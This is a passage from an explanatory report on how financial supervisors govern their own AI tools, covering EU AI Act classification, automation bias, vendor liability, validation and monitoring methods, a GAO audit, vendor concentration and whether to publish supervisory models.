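The tools in the first two rows fall outside the high-risk category for different reasons. The exception for detecting financial fraud covers a tool that looks for forged payslips, even if the bank later uses its findings in a credit decision. It doesn't cover money laundering checks, because the European Commission doesn't count them as detecting financial fraud. Those checks are outside the category only because they normally have nothing to do with creditworthiness. A bank that designed one model both to look for laundering and to score borrowers could bring the whole model under the high-risk rules.

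Insurers have less room to avoid the high-risk classification. William Fry, a law firm, notes that the draft has no fraud exception for tools that assess risks or set prices for life and health insurance. Such a tool remains high-risk even if it also detects fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system.

The exemption for capital calculation comes from recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Banking law still requires a bank to get a supervisor's approval before using a model to calculate its own capital requirements.

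Recital 59 of the EU AI Act exempts AI tools from the high-risk category for law enforcement when financial intelligence units use them for administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law. The exemption matters because an analyst's report can lead the police to investigate someone. If the police then use AI to profile that person, their tool may be high-risk even though the tool that flagged the payments was not.

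For authorities with both administrative and criminal powers, the classification depends on the task. According to the draft guidelines, administrative offences are excluded, but a country can't settle the question just by calling an offence administrative. Italy's securities regulator, for example, imposed fines for market manipulation that were administrative under Italian law, but the European Court of Human Rights treated them as criminal in 2014. A regulator that uses AI to profile traders in such cases should therefore not assume it is exempt.

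The high-risk rules in Annex III do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. They were postponed mainly because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the bodies that would apply the rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards had appeared by then. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

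The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. A bank flagged by a supervisor's model can't use this right if the model isn't high-risk, so it has to rely on the older rules about giving reasons, hearings and access to files.

### Does the final human decision help?

Several authorities told the World Bank that AI should not replace supervisors' judgement. Boeddu and colleagues recommend that supervisors keep final authority over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain their reasons. They warn that responsibility can otherwise be unclear. Of the 27 authorities they surveyed, 13 listed overreliance on AI or AI malfunctions among their five main risks.

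The principle is sound, but it assumes that the person who makes the final decision thinks it through. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can undermine that assumption. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, those volunteers were more likely to miss it than volunteers who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

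People in a supervisor's office have days to read a file, so their work differs greatly from tasks in a simulated cockpit. Experiments with officials are a closer comparison, and their results are less alarming. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands would follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. They found no such difference in two studies, with 605 and 904 participants, or in a third with 1,345 civil servants.

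That result suggests that officials trust an algorithm about as much as an expert, but they could be trusting both too much. The third study also took place shortly after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and the scandal may have made civil servants unusually careful.

Even a moderate bias towards agreeing with a model's flags could matter. Suppose the model wrongly flags 80 sound banks. Supervisors who read the files without knowing about the flags would clear 72 of the banks. If knowing about the flags makes them more suspicious and they clear only 48, 32 sound banks face further action instead of 8, even though a person made every decision.

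Fear of blame can also lead supervisors to defer to the model. A supervisor who dismisses a flag on a bank that later fails will have to explain why, while one who pursues a false alarm can say they were following the model. An authority that wants its staff to use their judgement therefore has to accept that some reasonable decisions to overrule the model will turn out badly.

A supervisory authority can also ask staff to write down their own view of a bank before they see the score. This takes more time, so it makes most sense for serious measures. It would also show how often staff change their minds after seeing the score, and in which direction.

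Judgement is especially important in conduct supervision, where staff decide whether a firm has treated its customers fairly. Boeddu and colleagues argue that new supervisors in this field should learn to make the core judgements without AI and be able to criticise an AI system's output. Established financial firms seem more worried than the authorities about losing human oversight. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 60% of these firms named it as a risk, compared with 42% of regulators.

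### When a bank buys the tool

Suppose a bank buys software to screen payments, and a fault in it lets criminals launder €50 million. The supervisor will hold the bank responsible. Financial regulators have long held that firms answer for the services they provide, whether they built the technology or bought it. Outsourcing rules require a bank to understand, monitor and challenge its suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act puts the most important technology suppliers under financial authorities' oversight, but the bank's responsibility stays the same.

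The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should be primarily accountable for harm from AI in finance:

| Answer | Financial firms | AI vendors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulated firm | 18% | 16% | 38% |
| Shared or joint liability | 22% | 24% | 9% |
| The vendor directly | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| It depends on the case | 35% | 39% | 29% |
| Other answers | 17% | 16% | 21% |

Regulators were about twice as likely as the other groups to choose the regulated firm, but most regulators chose something else. Few people in any group wanted vendors to be directly liable, even among the firms that buy from them.

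Shared and joint liability differ in who bears the loss if one side can't pay. Suppose a faulty tool costs customers €10 million, and a court finds the bank 70% responsible and the vendor 30%. Under shared liability, customers can claim €7 million from the bank and €3 million from the vendor. If the vendor is bankrupt, the customers lose the €3 million. Under joint liability, they can claim the whole €10 million from the bank, which must then try to recover €3 million from the vendor.

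The case for holding the bank responsible is that it chose the tool, decides how to use it and is the company the supervisor can inspect. Customers also know whom to complain to. If responsibility were divided, the bank and its supplier could blame each other, and the bank would have less reason to test the tools it buys.

The case for sharing responsibility with the vendor is that a bank often can't see how the product works. More than half of the vendors in the survey said their financial clients had little or no expertise in methods for explaining AI models. A small bank also has little power to demand changes from a large supplier, which may be the only company able to fix a fault.

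Keeping the bank responsible to customers and supervisors seems right, because both then always have someone to hold to account. The bank can still recover money from the vendor under their contract, but only if it negotiates, before signing, the right to test the software, see its error rates and claim for losses. Small banks may need to negotiate as a group to get such terms.

A bank's responsibility for its tools also gives it some freedom to choose them. In 2022 a Dutch appeals tribunal partly overturned a decision by the Netherlands' central bank against bunq, an online bank that relied on data analysis for some of its customer checks. The central bank had found bunq's approach inadequate. That dispute was about the bank's own technology, but a bank that wanted to challenge a supervisor's model would first have to find out that the supervisor had used one.

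### How much explanation is enough?

Some critics argue that important decisions should rely only on models that people can follow from start to finish. If people need a second model to estimate how the first one produced a score, the estimate can be wrong, and a bank that receives it may dispute factors that had little to do with its score.

Others regard explainability as one quality among several. In the Cambridge survey, 33% of regulators called it critical to their objectives, while 46% called it important but not the only factor. A more complex model may catch more wrongdoing, as Project Hertha's deep-learning model did with new types of crime. Full disclosure would also help firms avoid being flagged.

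Firms often cannot explain their own models. Only half of those surveyed used any explainability methods, and another 23% were unsure or said the question did not apply. The BIS Innovation Hub's Project Noor is developing tools that would let supervisors examine firms' models independently, though the firms would remain responsible for explaining them.

The two positions conflict less once the purpose of the tool is clear. A supervisor who uses a complex model to choose which 50 banks to inspect can reasonably keep its details secret, as long as inspectors then gather their own evidence. If the model's output helps justify a measure against a bank, the bank needs enough detail to find mistakes in that output. For a capital requirement based on an estimated loss of €400 million, that would include the bank's data used in the model, the main assumptions, and how much the estimate changes when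 those assumptions change. A supervisor who can't provide this should use a simpler model for that decision, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

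## Who checks the supervisors' own tools?

The authorities that use supervisory AI tools do most of the checking themselves. Auditors, parliaments and data-protection bodies can also examine these tools, but a 2025 audit of American regulators relied on documents and interviews and did not test whether any tool worked. Many authorities have too few staff who could run such tests. Authorities also often depend on the same technology companies as the firms they supervise.

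### Approving a project

*AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities* (Bains, Conde and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, sets out how an authority could check a tool from the first proposal to daily use. It adapts CRISP-DM, a method organisations have used to manage data projects for more than 20 years. The method has six phases, and a team can return to an earlier one whenever it finds a problem.

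| Phase | What the authority checks |
|---|---|
| Project foundation | Which supervisory problem the tool should solve, and how staff will measure success |
| Data understanding | Whether the data are relevant, accurate and lawful to use |
| Data preparation | How staff deal with missing or inconsistent entries, with a record of each choice |
| Modelling | How well the model does on new data and against other models |
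| Evaluation | Whether it helps supervisors, treats groups fairly and gives results that staff can explain |
| Deployment | Whether it fits existing systems and keeps working |

The paper is a guide and doesn't test whether authorities that follow these steps end up with better tools.

Under this approach, the more harm a faulty tool could do, the more senior the people who approve it. A department can take sole responsibility for a low-impact tool it uses. For a high-impact tool, such as a stress-testing model, Bains and colleagues suggest that a board committee decide how much risk to accept and approve the model before anyone uses it.

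They also recommend asking four yes-or-no questions before a project starts. Does the authority have valuable and rare data? Can its employees use the data to create solutions? Can its technology provide the solution? Does the solution comply with law and ethics? Each "yes" earns a point. Four points mean the project will probably succeed, three mean it needs critical changes, and zero means the authority should drop it.

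This scoring is flawed because an unlawful project with good data, staff and technology gets three points, the same as a lawful one with outdated computers. A public authority should treat a "no" to the legal question as a reason to stop, whatever the other answers are.

### Testing a tool before anyone relies on it

People who have spent a year building a model are poorly placed to find its faults. Bains and colleagues therefore recommend three layers of control: the department that uses the tool, a separate risk management function and independent auditors. The auditors need to understand complex models well enough to challenge them.

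Small authorities will struggle to do this. For those with few specialists, the same paper recommends filling three roles first: a supervisor who defines the problem, a data scientist and a software engineer. The engineer would both design the system and monitor how it performs. A team that small may have nobody left to validate the model independently. Two small authorities could validate each other's models instead.

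Testing for fairness requires choosing between measures. One measure that Bains and colleagues list is whether the false-alarm rate is the same in different groups. Suppose a model catches 80% of offenders and wrongly flags 10% of honest firms in each of two groups of 1,000 firms. In group A, 200 firms break the rules, and in group B, 50 do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged | 160 | 40 |
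| Honest firms flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 30% |

The model passes the test, but a flag in group B is wrong more than twice as often as one in group A. Adjusting the model to make flags equally reliable would make the error rates unequal. The authority has to decide which kind of equality matters more, preferably before it sees the results. Honest firms in group B have good reason to object if inspectors treat every flag as strong evidence.

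The next step is to run the new model, which Bains and colleagues call a challenger model, beside the existing method. The challenger receives the same data, but staff only record its predictions. Bains and colleagues give the example of FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence unit, which worked on a challenger to the model it used in overseeing money laundering controls.

Suppose the existing model and the challenger each flag 50 of 1,000 firms, and inspectors visit every flagged firm.

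| Flagged by | Firms | Firms with real problems |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 30 | 12 |
| Existing model only | 20 | 3 |
| Challenger only | 20 | 8 |

The challenger model finds 20 problems and the existing model finds 15. But if inspectors visit only the 50 firms that the existing model flagged, as they normally would, they will credit the challenger with 12 and may keep the worse model. A fair trial therefore also requires inspecting the 20 firms that only the challenger flagged and some of the 930 that neither model flagged.

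Many authorities don't seem to have reached this stage. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 63% of regulators said it was difficult to measure the value of their AI.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once a tool is in use, staff can check whether new data still resemble the data that the model learned from. One measure that Bains and colleagues mention is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

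D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) is the share of the training data at or below a value x, and F₂(x) is the corresponding share of the new data. D is the largest gap between the two at any value. For example, if 80% of payments in the training data were for €100 or less but only 65% of this month's are, the gap at €100 is 0.15. If no other amount has a larger gap, D is 0.15.

This check takes little effort because it needs no confirmed cases of crime. But D will rise if shops put up their prices, even if crime stays the same. D may barely change if launderers start sending ordinary-looking amounts, because their payments are a tiny share of the total. Bains and colleagues warn that a model trained six months ago may not detect methods that criminals have adopted in the past three months. Staff therefore also need to track how many flags are correct and investigate some cases the model rated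 as safe.

They also recommend that authorities keep an inventory of the models in use. For each high-impact model, the inventory should record the model's purpose, assumptions and limitations, the validation findings, and who validated it and when.

The paper recommends that the department using a model keep checking that the benefits justify the cost. It also recommends exit plans for tools from outside suppliers, but it has no separate step for withdrawing a live tool. An authority could go further by deciding in advance who can suspend a model and under what conditions, such as when fewer than one in ten flags is right for two quarters in a row. Otherwise, the decision may fall to the people who championed the tool.

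If a tool has been making mistakes, supervisors need to recheck the work it affected as well as switch it off. Suppose a coding error made a model underrate the risk at 40 banks for a year. Supervisors would need to reassess those banks, and they would need enough staff who can still do the work by hand. That is difficult if the authority has moved those people to other jobs.

### What an outside audit found

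The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers seven financial regulators' use of AI as of December 2024. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises member-owned lenders called credit unions, used AI to predict the figures in credit unions' quarterly reports. When a reported figure fell outside the predicted range, NCUA staff asked the credit union to check it. The SEC used AI to look for insider trading, and specialists reviewed the trades it flagged. The Federal Reserve used AI to search examination documents, which number from 100 to more than 1,000 for most banks.

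Officials at every regulator that used AI told GAO that staff always considered its output alongside other information. None of the seven regulators was using generative AI for supervision at the time, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, intended to start, so this may well have changed since.

All seven covered AI under their existing technology policies on matters such as data protection, security and outside software. The Federal Reserve had added policies on how staff design, develop and deploy AI systems. The NCUA had banned employees from using certain public AI tools on its devices, while the OCC and the SEC were still drafting AI-specific policies. The NCUA's ban may protect confidential data, but it does not show whether an approved tool is accurate.

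GAO based these findings on documents, lists of AI uses and interviews, so the assurance that staff don't rely on AI alone is the officials' own account. An auditor could test it by reading the files for 100 cases in which a model had made a prediction. If staff had agreed with the model every time and cited little other evidence, the "other information" would be a weak safeguard.

GAO looked more closely at what three of the regulators expect of banks. It compared their guidance on banks' models with an AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, using questions based on 19 categories and 72 subcategories of good practice. One analyst scored the guidance and another independently reviewed the scores. An auditor could use the same framework to assess the regulators' own tools.

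The audit's only new recommendation was also about the industry's models. It asked the NCUA to write more detailed guidance for credit unions.

### Parliaments, public lists and data protection

A legislature can question officials and change the law, but it may take a long time to act on an auditor's advice. In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider letting the NCUA examine the technology companies that credit unions rely on, as the other banking regulators can. By February 2025, Congress had not granted that power. The NCUA's chairman warned that using it could reduce the quality and quantity of services available to credit unions.

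Public inventories help outsiders begin to check supervisors' tools, but only if they are complete and up to date. The OCC had not published its 2024 inventory when GAO finished its work, so the auditors used information from OCC officials, which may have left out some tools. A list of uses is also a poor guide to quality, because an accurate model and a useless one can have the same description.

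Data-protection bodies can check whether an authority has a legal basis for using people's data and keeps the data secure. These checks matter most for tools that examine payments, complaints or messages. Bains and colleagues warn that people may not realise they are providing data through their phones and web tracking. But a model that scores banks on their accounts may use almost no personal data, so it could be badly wrong about every bank without giving a data-protection body any reason to intervene.

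### Too few people to do the checking

In a 2025 survey of 148 supervisors, 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovations, and 54% said they could not sufficiently assess or oversee AI tools and models. Fernández and colleagues, who cite these figures from the *State of SupTech Report*, worry mainly that supervisors will be unable to judge the AI that banks use, but supervisors need much the same skills to validate their own models.

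These are self-assessments, and they could be wrong in either direction. An authority that has tried to validate a neural network knows how hard it is and may rate itself too harshly, while one that has never tried may be too confident. The shortage is still plausible, because many authorities report difficulty hiring specialists. Bains and colleagues expect authorities that have validated their own models to be better at questioning banks about theirs.

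Supervisors also know little about the AI that firms use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked about 120 regulators what data they collect:

| Subject | Collect now | Plan to within two years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' use of AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Market movements linked by AI | 5% | 37% | 57% |

This makes it harder for supervisors to check their own tools. Danielsson and Uthemann advise supervisors to use models that differ from those used by the firms they oversee, but they can't follow that advice without knowing which models the firms use. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports a similar warning from the Financial Stability Board that limited data made dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to monitor.

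The simplest data to collect would be the names of the supplier and the model behind each important use. A supervisor could add these as two columns in an existing report without asking firms for technical detail.

### Using the same vendor as a bank

About 65% of regulators in the Cambridge survey had built internal processes on foundation models from outside companies. These are large, general-purpose models that users can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI was the most common supplier, used by 48% of regulators and 76% of financial firms. If regulators and firms chose independently, a regulator and a firm picked at random would both use OpenAI about 36% of the time. Some may use it only to draft emails, so this figure doesn't measure how much supervision depends on OpenAI.

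There is less overlap in cloud computing. Microsoft's Azure was the most common provider among regulators, with 39% using it, but Amazon led among firms. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 46% of regulators used no cloud provider. Among the rest, about seven in ten used Azure, so dependence on one company could grow quickly if more authorities move to the cloud and choose Azure too.

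A supervisor and a bank that use the same model may make the same mistakes, and sharing a vendor causes problems even when the model is accurate. Suppose a cloud provider fails and a large bank can't process payments. If the supervisor's monitoring system runs on the same cloud, it stops too, just when staff need to know which other banks are in trouble.

A vendor can also update the language model behind a supervisor's tool. The tool may then flag different clauses in the same contracts, and earlier validation will no longer apply. Banks that use the same model may change their behaviour at the same time, so the supervisor would have to work out whether the banks had changed, its own tool had changed, or both.

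Dependence on a vendor can also make an authority less willing to criticise it. If supervisors conclude that a vendor is unsafe for banks, they will have to explain why they still use it. But supervisors who use a product every day may understand its weaknesses better than those who have only read its documentation.

Once an authority has built its tools around one company's services, switching vendors is hard. Bains and colleagues note that some organisations use several cloud providers to avoid this. They recommend written contracts, independent checks on suppliers, and plans for recovery and exit. An authority should rehearse the exit plan on at least one important tool, because an untested plan may not work.

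An authority can also run the model on its own computers. South Korea's central bank has its own generative model on an isolated network, according to Fernández and colleagues. In Project AISE, the BIS is focusing on approaches that authorities can run locally, and it hopes to learn what governance authorities need before they experiment with real data.

A local model keeps confidential data inside the authority and works during a cloud failure. It is also easier to validate because it changes only when staff change it. But the authority needs staff to maintain the model, and if a supervisor and a bank each run a copy of the same public model, they will still share its errors. In the study by Gambacorta and colleagues, reliance on in-house development was more closely linked to early experiments, so an authority that builds everything itself may have fewer finished tools.

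Supervisors could instead examine the vendors, but their powers have gaps. Fernández and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act does not cover every company that develops AI models.

### Should authorities publish their models?

If a supervisor publishes its model, outsiders could find errors that the builders missed, but firms could also learn how to avoid being flagged. The ECB describes how it scores banks in its annual review, while Brazil's central bank keeps the method behind its alerts confidential.

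The harm from publishing a model depends on the easiest way to get a better score. If a model marks banks down for having little capital, and a bank can improve its score only by raising more, publication may make the bank safer. But a launderer who knows that a model flags accounts that send money on within an hour of receiving it can avoid the flag by waiting longer. The case for publishing is therefore much stronger for a model of bank soundness than for one that detects crime, though banks can also manipulate some of their figures.

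Secrecy may not last anyway. A consultancy with 200 banks as clients can compare the ones supervisors contacted with the rest and work out roughly what triggers a flag. Small banks that can't afford the consultancy would be at a disadvantage. The authority would have given up outside testing to protect a secret that the best-resourced firms already knew much of.

Several arrangements fall between full publication and full secrecy:

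| Arrangement | What outsiders can examine | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed public inventory | Purpose, types of data, error rates and date of last validation | Thresholds and weights |
| Confidential access for an auditor | The whole model and its past results, seen only by the auditor | Everything the auditor doesn't publish |
| Controlled testing by researchers | How the model treats invented firms that the researchers submit | The code and real firms' data |
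| Delayed publication | The whole of a retired model | The current model |

Controlled testing needs a query limit, because someone who can submit thousands of invented firms could reconstruct the thresholds. Delayed publication is safe only if the new model differs enough from the old one.

The first two seem the best place to start. The internal inventory that Bains and colleagues recommend would already contain much of what a public inventory needs, so publishing one would take little extra work. The auditor can then check the published error rates against the authority's own files and report on them without revealing the model. If a report shows that the model wrongly flags 9% of sound small banks but only 4% of sound large ones, small banks have grounds to demand an explanation, and the report doesn't show any bank how to avoid being flagged.
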